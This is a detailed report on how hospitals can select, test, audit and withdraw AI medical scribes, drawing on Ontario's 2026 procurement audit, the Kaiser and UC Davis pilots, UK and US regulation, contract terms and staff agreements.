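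Expert bodies generally want patients involved in AI oversight. *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* notes that the US National Academy of Medicine's code of conduct for AI calls for oversight teams that include clinicians, data scientists, ethicists and patient representatives. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a surgical society, recommends something similar. Practice is less consistent, and in Idnay's survey, none of the institutions without a formal AI committee involved patients or community representatives.

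The Mayo Clinic has a board of patients and community members that advises its leaders on AI. According to *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence*, researchers, clinicians and administrators can present projects to the board, which has written a framework for judging them. The board has no vote, but an advisory role is probably enough for most questions about a scribe, since patients can't easily judge whether a draft has the right dose. They have a stronger claim to a vote on how the clinic asks for consent, how long the vendor keeps the recording and how a patient can have the microphone turned off.

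## How to run a selection in which clinical judgement counts

Clinicians can take part in choosing a product and still have almost no effect on the result. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had medical professionals judge notes from competing AI scribes. They found serious mistakes, but the scoring rules gave those mistakes so little weight that the agency approved the products anyway. The Auditor General of Ontario's May 2026 audit, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, lists the scores.

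### Ontario's 530 points

Supply Ontario wanted a list of approved vendors from which doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists could buy an AI scribe. It sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and each returned the notes its software had written. The evaluators came from OntarioMD, which supports doctors in using digital tools, and from Ontario Health, a provincial agency.

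All 20 vendors that won approval produced notes with faults. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy, blood tests nobody had mentioned, or the statement "no masses found". Seventeen left out key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one of their two notes.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average approved vendor |
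|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| System security controls | 63 | 45 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Independent security audit (SOC 2 Type 2) | 20 | 7 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| Assessments of threats and privacy risks | 10 | 3 |
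| Total | 530 | 405 |

A bidder needed 371 points, 70% of the total, and no line had a minimum score. It could therefore lose up to 159 points on any combination of lines. A bidder that scored zero on accuracy, bias controls and all three security lines would lose 123 points and could still reach 407, two more than the average approved vendor.

A company that got no points for its presence in Ontario could score at most 371, and would have passed only with full marks on everything else, including its notes and security.

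These are calculations from the rules, and the Auditor General does not report that anyone won approval with a zero for accuracy. But they show why heavier weights alone would not have solved the problem. If Supply Ontario had tripled the points for accuracy to 60 and taken the extra 40 from presence in Ontario, a bidder with zero for accuracy could still have scored 470.

A minimum threshold is a score on one criterion below which the buyer rejects a product, whatever its total. If Supply Ontario had applied its own 70% standard to accuracy, each bidder would have needed at least 14 of the 20 points. An approved vendor with the average score of 12 would have failed. Some of the 20 approved vendors may have scored 14 or more, and doctors could then have chosen among those.

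### Supply Ontario's response, and the age of the tests

Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, bias, security and privacy more weight, arguing that the mandatory and scored criteria together already gave them enough. This argument has some merit, because bidders had to meet requirements for security and comprehensive notes before the agency scored them. However, bidders only had to declare that they met those requirements, which would have done little to keep out a product that wrote bad notes.

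The agency did agree to set minimum thresholds in future, which is the more useful of the two changes. Its response mentions thresholds for security and privacy but not accuracy, so it is unclear whether a product that records the wrong drug could still pass.

Will Falk, a consultant in Toronto, objected that the audit judged old software. "2024-era scribes hallucinated is not news," he said in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). He added that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. He sees the choice now as between governing scribes formally and pushing clinicians back to unmanaged consumer tools.

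Falk is right that the results aren't a current error rate, because the tests took place before the list opened in April 2025 and the products have probably improved since. But the scoring rules would let through a bad product from any year. If scribes change this fast, an approval from 2025 is also poor evidence about the version a doctor buys today, which is a reason to test again. *Scaling Up* (2026), the C.D. Howe Institute's account of a meeting where the Auditor General presented her findings, reports that participants reached much the same conclusion and called for regular evaluation.

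### A procedure in seven steps

The procedure below lets clinicians stop a product on the basis of what they find. It draws on Ontario's mistakes and on NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which is for health organisations that want to adopt a scribe. Nobody appears to have compared the procedure with a simpler one, so a hospital should judge each step by the reasons for it.

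| Step | Who leads | Who decides what |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the problem | Clinicians who will use the tool | Finance staff set a spending limit |
| 2. Set mandatory requirements | The IT lead | Security and legal staff can each exclude a product |
| 3. Test the remaining products live | A clinician, with help from IT | The clinician chooses the recordings |
| 4. Score the notes blind | Clinicians, including a pharmacist | Only the scorers can change a score |
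| 5. Apply minimum thresholds | The chair of the committee | Nobody can waive a threshold after seeing the scores |
| 6. Pilot one or two products | A clinician in each department | The person responsible for clinical safety can stop the pilot |
| 7. Decide | The whole committee | Clinicians vote, finance compares prices, and legal staff approve the contract |

To guide a purchase, the hospital needs a more precise definition of its problem than "doctors spend too long on notes". A hospital whose doctors finish their notes at home has a different problem from one whose notes leave out what the next clinician needs. The first hospital may not need a scribe at all, since Rotenstein's study found no significant change in work outside normal hours, and shorter note templates might help more. The clinicians should also write down which visits the tool has to handle and how they will know that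 it has helped. Finance staff should set their price limit at this stage, so that price isn't used to dispute the clinical scores later.

The hospital should set **mandatory pass-or-fail requirements** and ask vendors for documents proving they meet them. One useful document is a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. In Ontario, 11 of the 20 approved vendors supplied neither this report nor a comparable certificate. The rules let bidders give a date by which they would send their documents instead. When a vendor did send the report, evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and noted any exceptions, but they did not check whether it covered the risks of AI. Supply Ontario also relied on the vendors' own statements that patients' data stayed in Canada.

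Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use scribes, consider this reliance on vendors' own statements a more important finding than the errors in the notes. They write in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that doctors had been assured that approved products met provincial requirements. They also mention that journalists found one approved vendor had used testimonials from doctors who did not exist.

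Clinicians can't easily check such claims. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint about scribes on the British market, notes that they lack support in verifying what vendors say about regulation and data. Security and legal staff should therefore make the final decision at this step. Clinicians can add requirements, for example that the reviewer can open the transcript from the note. Integration with the patient record is another sensible requirement, and NHS England regards it as essential.

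### Testing every product on the same recordings

Ontario's bidders generated their notes out of the evaluators' sight and signed a statement that they had not edited them. A vendor could have run each recording several times, sent the best note and still signed truthfully. If a product makes a serious mistake in half of its notes, at random, and the vendor sends the best of three attempts, evaluators will see a serious mistake in only one note in eight. The Auditor General didn't find that any vendor had done this, but recommended compulsory live demonstrations, which Supply Ontario has agreed to consider.

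A hospital can avoid the problem by playing the recordings itself. It can run all the products at the same time, each on its own phone or tablet, and keep the first note from each. Thirty recordings of 15 minutes take seven and a half hours to play. The devices should stand where they would in a consulting room, because microphone position can affect the result.

The hospital's clinicians should stage the visits themselves, so that no vendor has seen the material before. Most should be ordinary visits. The rest should include background noise, patients and doctors with different accents, a patient with a speech impairment, a telephone call, a psychiatric visit, a relative who talks about his own illness, and a doctor who suggests a drug and then changes her mind. Ontario asked vendors to describe how they controlled for bias but did not ask for test results. A scribe can misunderstand many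 of the hospital's patients even when its vendor describes an excellent process.

Before anyone sees a draft, two clinicians should listen to each recording and write down what the note must contain and which errors would be serious. For the woman with the cough, the list would include stopping lisinopril, starting losartan at 25 mg, no swelling of the lips, and a blood test in two weeks. They should also decide whether a fact in the wrong section counts as missing. The order matters because reviewers' instructions can change an error rate more than the choice of product does.

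Someone outside the scoring team then removes the product names and gives all the notes the same layout. Two clinicians score each note separately, and a third settles disagreements. Four products and 30 recordings produce 120 notes. At five minutes a note, scoring each one twice takes 20 hours, or two and a half hours each for a team of eight. Listening to the recordings and writing the lists takes at least another 15 hours. The total of at least 35 hours is a modest part of the 160 hours assumed earlier for a whole selection.

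### Why two recordings are too few

If a product makes a particular mistake in a share *p* of visits, the chance that the mistake doesn't appear in any of *n* recordings is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the mistake occurs in 10% of visits, the chance that it appears in neither of two recordings is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

| The mistake occurs in | Hidden after 2 recordings | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
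| 10% of visits | 81% | 35% | 4% | 0.2% | Almost never |
| 5% of visits | 90% | 60% | 21% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 2% of visits | 96% | 82% | 55% | 30% | 13% |
| 1% of visits | 98% | 90% | 74% | 55% | 37% |

Thirty recordings will expose most common mistakes but miss many rare ones. If a product makes no serious mistake in 30 recordings, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 10%. After 100 recordings without a serious mistake, that upper limit falls to about 3%.

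A product's results can depend heavily on the recording used to test it. In Ontario, 17 products missed key mental health details in at least one of two tests, but only six missed them in both. Some of the other 11 would have looked fine if they had been tested on a single recording.

The table's figures hold only if scorers notice every mistake on the page. If each scorer notices only two thirds of them, the chance that a mistake that occurs in 10% of visits goes unnoticed in 30 recordings rises from 4% to 13%. A second scorer who works independently lowers it to about 6%, which is the main reason to have two.

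The same arithmetic applies to each group of patients separately. If five of the 30 recordings feature a strong accent, a mistake that occurs in 10% of such visits has a 59% chance of appearing in none of them. If the scribe fails with half of these patients, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five recordings will show it. A hospital where many patients share an accent or speak through interpreters should make more recordings that feature that accent or an interpreter.

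Thirty recordings are also too few to rank products of similar quality. They are better suited to weeding out the bad ones.

### Thresholds, pilot and decision

The committee should set the thresholds before the test. Rejecting every product that makes a serious mistake could exclude a good one by chance. With 30 recordings, a scribe that makes serious mistakes in 1% of visits would fail such a rule 26% of the time. If the rule allows one serious mistake, this scribe passes 96% of the time, but a much worse one, with serious mistakes in 10% of visits, passes 18% of the time. With 60 recordings and one serious mistake still allowed, the worse scribe passes only about 1% of the time and the good one 88%.

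A reasonable compromise is to allow one serious mistake in 30 recordings, and then to use 30 more recordings to test any product that passes. Separate thresholds for drugs and allergies, and for each group of patients, keep good results elsewhere from hiding a dangerous weakness. If no product passes, the hospital should wait rather than lower its thresholds.

The pilot, a limited trial in real care, covers what staged visits can't, such as interrupted conversations, a slow network and notes that arrive in the wrong part of the record. NHS England allows pilots of up to four months and requires the vendor to meet all the compliance rules from the first day. Participants should include clinicians who doubt that the tool will help them, since enthusiasts may put up with making more corrections. Somebody other than the users should check a sample of drafts against the audio, using the same written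 standard as in the test. The hospital should also decide in advance what would end the pilot early, because after months of work people may find reasons to carry on.

The committee makes its final decision by comparing price, time savings and clinicians' preferences among the products that passed every threshold. A scribe that failed the threshold for drugs is excluded, even if it is cheaper. The committee may also decide to buy nothing. It should write down its reasons, particularly if it overrules most of its clinicians.

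### What a scribe's legal status tells a buyer

Sources conflict on whether an AI scribe is a medical device in the United Kingdom. In May 2026, the Auditor General of Ontario presented English practice as a model and reported that NHS organisations should use only scribes registered as Class I devices, the lowest-risk class. In August, Stanciuc reported that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) had not classified scribes as devices.

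The NHS position changed between the two reports. NHS England (2025) had required Class I status from any vendor that wanted to join its national registry of suppliers. On 29 July 2026 the regulator, the MHRA, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), which explains how it applies the existing law. A scribe is not a device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a consultation, draft letters or suggest billing and clinical codes for a clinician to review. A product is a device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or places orders without a clinician's review. Stanciuc's statement is right for ordinary scribes but too broad for products with these further functions.

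Whether a product counts as a medical device can depend as much on its maker's claims as on the software. In one of the MHRA's examples, two scribes work identically, but one is a device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The MHRA does not accept that a small-print disclaimer exempts a product if the sales material implies a medical use. Software that only arranges what the clinician said into a list of orders for her to confirm is not a device. It is less clear how the MHRA would treat a product that fills in a dose nobody mentioned.

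The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that a summary already involves judgement about what is clinically important, and that more responsibility will now fall on clinicians and hospitals. Scribes' summaries do involve such judgement, but the old requirement for device status protected buyers less than it seemed to. Only devices in Class IIa and above need certification by an outside body, so a scribe could be in Class I without any independent test of its notes. The trade association techUK points out in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) that NHS buyers may still demand device status.

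The English registry doesn't replace a buyer's own test either. Vendors certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete, without endorsing any vendor.

In the United States, a 2016 law excludes some administrative and record-keeping software from the definition of a medical device, and vendors generally sell scribes as documentation tools. Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at the hospital system MedStar Health, told HealthDay that there is "currently no safeguard in place" to vet scribe software at the federal level. So hospitals in both countries can adopt an ordinary scribe whose accuracy no regulator has checked. If a vendor does call its product a medical device, the buyer should ask which function makes it one and who tested that function.

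### The American transparency rules

American buyers are also about to lose some information. In December 2025 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic record systems, proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. After many objections, ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removed 14 and revised seven. The rule was published on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December.

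One of the revisions ends the requirement for "model cards", which tell clinicians how a developer built and tested an AI tool and what data it used. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), developers of certified systems also no longer have to follow ONC's risk-management requirements for predictive tools. The government argued that few clinicians had looked at the cards. Hospitals and doctors' organisations wanted to keep them, and the American Hospital Association called the information critical for trust and patient safety. The loss is probably small for scribes, because the requirement covered decision-support tools in certified record systems. A separate product that only writes notes may never have needed a card.

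ONC also proposed to drop its requirement for user testing, in which developers try out their record systems on doctors and nurses, but it is less clear whether that requirement survived. Legal 500 lists the design criteria for quality management and accessibility among those that ONC kept, but not "safety-enhanced design", which covers user testing. One developer's vice president told HealthDay that even under the proposal, companies would still have to do the tests but would not have to report the results to the government. A buyer should therefore ask the developer for the results and not assume that a certified product comes with them.

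Britain may move in the opposite direction. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare have been accepted, and that manufacturers may increasingly have to provide model cards. It is not yet clear whether this requirement would cover scribes that aren't medical devices.

Vendors often have better information than any regulator requires them to publish. Abridge told HealthDay that it compares each new version of its software directly with earlier ones and monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and comments. A hospital should ask for the comparisons, including the number of serious errors and how the vendor defines "serious". Edits and ratings are less useful because they don't reveal errors that clinicians overlooked.

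### Contract terms clinicians should ask for

With fewer disclosure rules, buyers rely more on the contract to get information about a tool. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* points out that developers of predictive tools may still owe their customers information under existing agreements. Lawyers will negotiate the wording, but clinicians should tell them which terms affect the safety of the notes.

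| Term | Reason |
|---|---|
| Notice of every model update, with time to retest and the right to delay it | An update can introduce new kinds of mistakes overnight |
| A maximum rate of serious errors, and the right to leave if the product exceeds it | Otherwise the accuracy threshold stops mattering on the day of purchase |
| Access to the transcript and audio for a fixed period, followed by deletion | Reviewers and auditors need something to compare the note with |
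| Prompt warning of serious errors that other customers report | Doctors can look for swapped drugs if they know about them |
| The right to test the product and share the results | For contractual reasons, the researchers in the Veterans study didn't name the vendors whose scribes they tested |
| New features stay off until the hospital approves them | Suggested diagnoses could turn the scribe into a medical device and need a separate test |
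| The vendor pays its share when a defect in the software harms a patient | Otherwise the clinician and the hospital may bear the whole cost |
| No use of recordings to train software without the hospital's permission | Patients agreed to the recording for their own care |
| No minimum number of AI-drafted notes | Clinicians must remain free to write their own |

The first term may be the most important, because every test result applies to one version of the product. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the MHRA, tells hospital boards to secure the right to monitor performance and manage changes throughout the contract, including when the vendor updates its AI model. The hospital can retest the product on its 30 recordings after each major update, replacing some each time so that the vendor can't tune its software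 to the test.

Vendors may resist promising an error rate, since the rate depends on who counts the errors and how. The hospital can answer this objection by attaching its written standard to the contract. NHS England warns that an NHS organisation may remain liable for patient harm even if the software was at fault, because it can't pass on its duty of care. A clear contract clause at least helps it recover some of the money it pays out.

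Guarantees of availability also need a closer look, because even 99.9%, the example NHS England gives, allows almost nine hours of failure a year. Clinicians should make sure they can write a note by hand if the scribe stops working during a clinic.

A three-doctor practice can rarely obtain such terms or organise 30 recordings, but it can join a larger purchase. Canada Health Infoway, a national organisation for digital health, offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a funded one-year licence for an AI scribe. An advisory group set the requirements and helped test the vendors, with live demonstrations, and most regions then let clinicians choose any product on the resulting list. The C.D. Howe Institute reports that about 90% of users rated their scribe as valuable, though this measures satisfaction, not accuracy. A practice that buys from such a list can still stage ten of its own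 typical visits in an afternoon or two. If a scribe makes a given mistake in a quarter of visits, ten recordings have about a 94% chance of showing it at least once.

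## Putting a tool into use, auditing review and withdrawing it

An AI scribe that passed every test can still do badly in a clinic where the templates don't fit or the doctors have stopped reading the drafts. The hospital can prevent some of these problems when it introduces the tool, and has to measure the others.

### From the contract to the clinic

The clinicians in each department should first agree on the draft's format, including which sections the software leaves blank. Feldheim (2025) reports in *AI scribes save 15,000 hours—and restore the human side of medicine* that at The Permanente Medical Group, the doctors' organisation of Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, doctors who seldom used the scribe complained that it didn't work with their note templates. A psychiatry department may want the software to draft only the history, and a teaching clinic may want a short draft that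 fits the supervisor's statement. A billing coder should see the template too, because billing codes can lack support if the template no longer pulls the visit's diagnoses into the note. Extra functions such as order drafting should stay off until clinicians have tested them separately.

Training often covers only which buttons to press. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues that their training was generic and that they wanted instruction for their own role and specialty, including how to ask patients for consent. A hospital that has tested products on its own recordings already has better training material in the drafts from those tests. Clinicians can review four of the drafts with the errors left in, then compare what they found with the list of known errors. This takes about an hour and shows them the mistakes their product makes.

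The tool should start in two or three departments, including at least one that expects trouble with it. Other departments should join only after the clinical lead has read the error reports and the first audit. A staged start delays the benefit for those departments, but it lets the hospital protect them if the first weeks go badly.

The clinical lead should be a named clinician who still sees patients and uses the tool. She reads the error reports, organises the audits, deals with the vendor and can pause the tool. For a hospital with 100 users, half a day a week seems a reasonable estimate for this work, or about 52 hours a quarter. An audit of 100 notes would take 33 of those hours. The hospital should pay for this time, because otherwise she will do the work in the evenings, which the scribe was meant to free.

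Anyone who finds an error needs a quick way to report it, ideally a button in the note itself. Pharmacists, nurses and coders need the button as much as doctors do, because they find errors the signer missed. Each report should reach both the lead and the clinician who signed, so somebody corrects the note. The number of reports is a poor measure of accuracy, since it also rises when staff become more willing to report.

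### What clinicians decided at Kaiser

Kaiser's rollout is among the largest and best documented. Greene's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* describes a 10-week pilot of an AI scribe in early 2024, before Kaiser extended it to 600 medical offices and 40 hospitals. More than 1,000 physicians used it in 63,000 visits. Kaiser's Northern California group had already run a pilot with a different vendor's product.

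Individual clinicians decided whether to use the scribe and what to keep of each draft. Physicians sat on the quality team with administrators, safety officers and evaluators. The team gave each specialty its own findings so that the specialty could fit the tool to its work. Kaiser's executives, some of whom are doctors, decided whether to continue. In Greene's account, the physicians who tried the scribe gave feedback but did not vote on that decision.

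Physicians rated about 8,800 drafts, from 14% of the visits. They gave 78% of these drafts four or five stars and 7%, or about 600, one or two stars. A separate questionnaire drew 1,252 responses, with an average score of 4.35 out of 5; thoroughness scored lowest. Two members of the quality team read more than 3,600 written comments, which were probably more useful than the stars because they described what had gone wrong. Some users reported that the software confused speakers, left things out or made false assumptions. The vendor quickly made improvements in response.

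A study co-author said that Kaiser had found "no evidence of harm". That is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because a doctor who overlooks an invented symptom may give the draft five stars, and Kaiser keeps no audio that anyone could use to check the draft later.

Claims about benefits also need checking. AMA's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day* reports that most users at the Northern California group save an hour a day, but Feldheim's total of 15,791 hours saved over 2.6 million visits averages about 22 seconds a visit.

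Paul Boyer, the Kaiser psychotherapist who finds that the scribe misses emotional tone, told HealthDay that it is "not super useful" and that he and his colleagues end up correcting its notes. Yet Feldheim lists mental health among the departments with the highest adoption. Both can be true, because adoption shows how often people turn the software on, and a psychiatrist may benefit from a draft that a psychotherapist finds useless. The Northern California group also changed vendors during the period Feldheim describes.

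Kaiser's good average scores don't refute Boyer's complaint, because the pilot recruited physicians and two thirds of the questionnaire responses came from primary care. A clinical lead who hears such a complaint could ask five therapists to check ten drafts each for missing or misleading accounts of mood and manner. If most drafts fail, the department should stop using the scribe for those sections or altogether. Boyer says he can mostly ignore the scribe for now, so the poor drafts are less of a burden to him than they would be if he had to use them.

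### How to tell whether review takes place

OntarioMD advised the province's doctors to check AI-drafted notes, but the approved AI scribes didn't make them confirm they had. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that vendors build in a compulsory confirmation. Supply Ontario agreed with the recommendation, but promised only to check with vendors whether this would be feasible in future purchases.

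Castro (2026), in *AI in clinical documentation*, goes further, arguing that no AI recommendation should carry authority without "explicit, documented human attestation". He points out that clicking "sign" is not the same as authorship. But a second click has the same weakness, since a doctor who ticks a box twenty times a day will soon do it by reflex. It still reminds the doctor of the duty and prevents anyone from later claiming ignorance of it. Confirmation might work better if the doctor had to confirm each drug, dose and allergy on a list, though this would take longer and nobody seems to have tested it.

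A hospital can choose among four measures of review:

| Measure | What it proves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before signing | The clinician claimed to have reviewed the note | The tick may be a reflex |
| Share of words changed | Somebody altered the text | An unedited draft may be correct, and an edited one may still have the wrong dose |
| Time spent on the draft | A few seconds are too short to read a long note | The clinician may have read it on another screen, or left it open during a phone call |
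| Comparison of the draft and the signed note with a recording | Which errors the clinician removed and which remain | Auditors miss errors too, and a recording lacks whatever nobody said aloud |

The time a doctor takes to sign a note is most informative when it is very short. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 400-word note takes 100 seconds to read, so a doctor who signs it after five seconds can't have read it all. Twenty seconds is harder to interpret, because it may be enough to check the main items in a note about a repeat visit that the doctor remembers well.

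Editing rates are weak evidence because the size of a change has little to do with its importance. Restoring a missing "no" in a 300-word note changes about 0.3% of the words, while replacing everyday terms with medical ones changes far more and may not correct any errors. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians edit for style, billing and legal protection as well as accuracy, so a high editing rate doesn't show that the drafts were wrong.

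Measuring the detection rate requires recordings of the visits. Someone other than the signer listens to each recording, lists the errors in the draft and checks which remain in the signed note. Suppose 100 drafts contain 30 errors and clinicians remove 20. The detection rate is 67%, but with so few errors the true figure could be anywhere from about half to four fifths. That range is narrow enough to judge review across the hospital, but the data can't be used to judge one doctor, whose drafts may have contained only two of the errors.

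The hospital can do this only if it has the audio, because a transcript may contain the same mishearings as the note. The hospital could keep the recordings of a small random sample of visits for 30 days, with the patients' agreement, and delete the rest as usual.

### The Davis pilot as a model

Few hospitals will start with recordings. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a less demanding audit by Sandra Taylor and colleagues at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. Each agreed to rate ten drafts on each of two days. They used a form to report omissions, fabrications, bias, and accidental inclusions, which were things people said that didn't belong in the note or that the software attributed to the wrong person. They also rated the harm each error could do if left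 uncorrected, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). Filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds.

They rated 356 drafts:

| Error | Drafts affected | Share | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 | 18.0% | 7 |
| Fabrication | 41 | 11.5% | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 | 9.3% | 5 |
| Bias | 4 | 1.1% | 2 |

Omissions were the most common errors, but physicians rated a larger share of the fabrications as serious. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one serious error, such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain when that wasn't the plan, or a statement that the patient had diabetes. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts had at least one serious error.

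A hospital that copies this audit should count the serious errors instead of using the summary score. Taylor and colleagues gave each draft up to one point for each of the four error types and deducted 0.2 points per level of severity, so a draft with a single error of the highest severity still scores 3 out of 4. Nineteen drafts had a serious error, but only 11 scored below 3.

The main weakness is that the physicians rated drafts of their own visits. They know best what they meant, but a doctor who has forgotten a symptom won't report it missing, even though the form sensibly asked whether the draft lacked anything they would have written. Half of the ratings came more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter more than 21 hours after. If the physicians noticed only half of the serious errors, the true share of drafts with one would be nearer 11%.

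The severity ratings were also one physician's judgment, with no second rater. The physician gave a 3 to a false statement that the patient was taking methadone, and a 2 to a draft that listed a spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's. Other doctors might have rated either error higher. The published counts also appear to leave out errors rated 0, such as a record of advice on substance abuse that the clinician never gave.

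The physicians completed only 57% of the 620 ratings the team asked for, and the busiest may have skipped the most. They also rated only the software's drafts, so the results don't measure whether the signed notes were any better.

The pilot illustrates why editing rates mislead. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed about a third of the words but reported no errors in any of the 26 drafts they rated. Evidently, they were either rewriting acceptable drafts or not counting what they corrected as errors. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply editing figures for only 960 individual notes, so a hospital should check that it can get these data before relying on them.

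A sensible adaptation would keep the short form for routine use and have a second clinician check a tenth of the rated drafts against recordings. Comparing the two sets of results would show roughly how much the physicians overlook.

### How many notes to audit

As with the test recordings, if an audit of 100 notes finds no serious errors, the true rate could still be up to about 3%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of notes.

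| Signed notes checked | Highest plausible rate if none has a serious error | If one has | If three have | Hours at 20 minutes a note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% | 24% | 10 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% | 33 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 100 |

If 100 doctors at a hospital each sign 20 AI-drafted notes a week, an error rate of 3% would mean 60 notes with a serious error every week. Finding no serious errors in an audit of 100 notes is therefore only limited reassurance, although an audit of that size would reveal a very bad tool. If the auditors notice only two thirds of the serious errors, the upper limit on the error rate after a clean audit rises from 3% to 4.4%.

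The calculation requires a random sample of all signed notes, and clinicians shouldn't pick their own. The lead can also check notes that are more likely to be wrong, such as those from visits with an interpreter or those signed within seconds. She should count these separately, because adding them to the random sample would distort the rate.

### What staff agreements contain

Editing rates and signing times are also data about employees, who may reasonably fear that managers will use an audit to discipline them. Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), an article that negotiators agreed on 22 August 2025, partly addresses this fear. It requires Kaiser to inform the union, following local practice, of any new AI technology for monitoring productivity or performance. A dashboard that ranks clinicians by how fast they sign might qualify if it uses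 AI, though the wording is ambiguous. Disputes over this duty go through the local contracts, not the national procedure.

The article requires AI used in clinical work to complement professional judgement "with human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate". It doesn't define "appropriate", set a minimum time for review, or give staff the right to refuse a scribe or the power to pause one. At national level, staff have influence through a task force of five union and five management members. The task force discusses projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets and makes recommendations, but this gives staff no vote or veto.

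Kochan, Kelly and Minster observed the talks between Kaiser and the unions, which took more than 150 hours, and describe them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026). The unions wanted to be involved from the moment someone defines the problem a tool should solve. Managers doubted that this was feasible, because some plans are confidential and many parts of Kaiser make their own technology decisions. Under the final text, employees' input "may include" problem identification, among other stages.

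Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark, but Kochan had already presented both sides with a framework for involving workers, so he has a stake in its success. They concede that much depends on whether the task force includes the executives who decide on technology spending. Their summary, which an AI program drafted and they edited, quotes the sentence about professional judgement but stops just before the words on human evaluation. The cut may be deliberate, but anyone who relies on the summary will miss the words that matter most to a clinician who signs AI drafts.

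The Alliance represents about 62,000 nurses, technicians and other staff. Pasadena Now reports that one of its member unions, UNAC/UHCP, includes nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Many of them sign their own notes. UNAC/UHCP's *2025 Kaiser Bargaining National Tentative Agreements* (2026) sets a four-year term for its Kaiser contracts, ending on 30 September 2029. The software will change many times before then, so procedures for handling changes are more useful than rules about today's products.

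The union representing more than 4,000 nurses at the NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals reached a tentative deal with management in February 2026. The union says the deal includes safeguards on AI for the first time (Fortune, 2026). "Safeguards" could mean anything from advance notice to a veto, so staff elsewhere who want to copy the deal need the wording of the clause.

For AI scribes, a useful agreement would promise that nobody will be disciplined for their editing rate alone, that clinicians can write their own notes without penalty, and that the availability of a scribe won't lead to shorter appointments. The first promise also makes audits more reliable, because a doctor who knows that her manager counts edits can easily raise her rate by changing a few harmless words in every note.

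### When the software changes

An audit, like the test before purchase, applies to only one version of the software. During Kaiser's pilot the vendor kept improving its product, so the ratings from the first week and the tenth may describe noticeably different software. Feldheim reports that use continued without interruption when the Northern California group changed vendors. This shows that doctors accepted the new product, but it doesn't show whether its notes were as accurate as the old one's. Updates don't always make a measurable difference, and Consultant360 summarises a study that observed no drift in an AI scribe's performance.

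Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of notes that clinicians edit heavily and the share they leave unedited. If the unedited share doubles from 15% to 30% after an update, the drafts may have improved or clinicians may have become less careful, and an audit is needed to find out which.

After a major update, the hospital should repeat its test and give the new version to a few clinicians first. It should also store the version number with every draft. If the vendor updates the software monthly, a quarterly audit of 100 notes covers three versions with about 33 notes each. Even if the audit finds no errors, the error rate for any one version could still be up to about 9%. The hospital could audit more notes or ask the vendor to release changes less often.

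### Pausing and withdrawing the tool

The hospital should write its rule for pausing the tool before the first patient visit, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the tool. For example:

The clinical lead stops the scribe in all departments if an audit of 100 signed notes finds three or more with a serious error, or if the software files a draft in the wrong patient's chart. If staff report the same serious error twice within 30 days, the lead switches off the function that caused it. Only the selection committee can restart the scribe, after a new test.

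The choice of three errors is a compromise. The table gives the chance that an audit of 100 notes triggers a pause:

| Signed notes with a serious error | Trigger of two | Trigger of three | Trigger of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 8% | 2% |
| 3% | 81% | 58% | 35% |
| 5% | 96% | 88% | 74% |

If the hospital considers a 1% rate acceptable and audits every quarter, a trigger of three gives it about a 28% chance of at least one needless pause a year. During each pause, doctors would have to write their own notes for a week or two. A trigger of four would make needless pauses rarer, but one audit in four would miss a 5% rate.

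The threshold for pausing the scribe also depends on how good the notes were before. Before introducing the scribe, the hospital should audit 100 notes that clinicians wrote themselves, by the same standard. If three of those contain a serious error, pausing the scribe at three would send doctors back to a method that is no safer.

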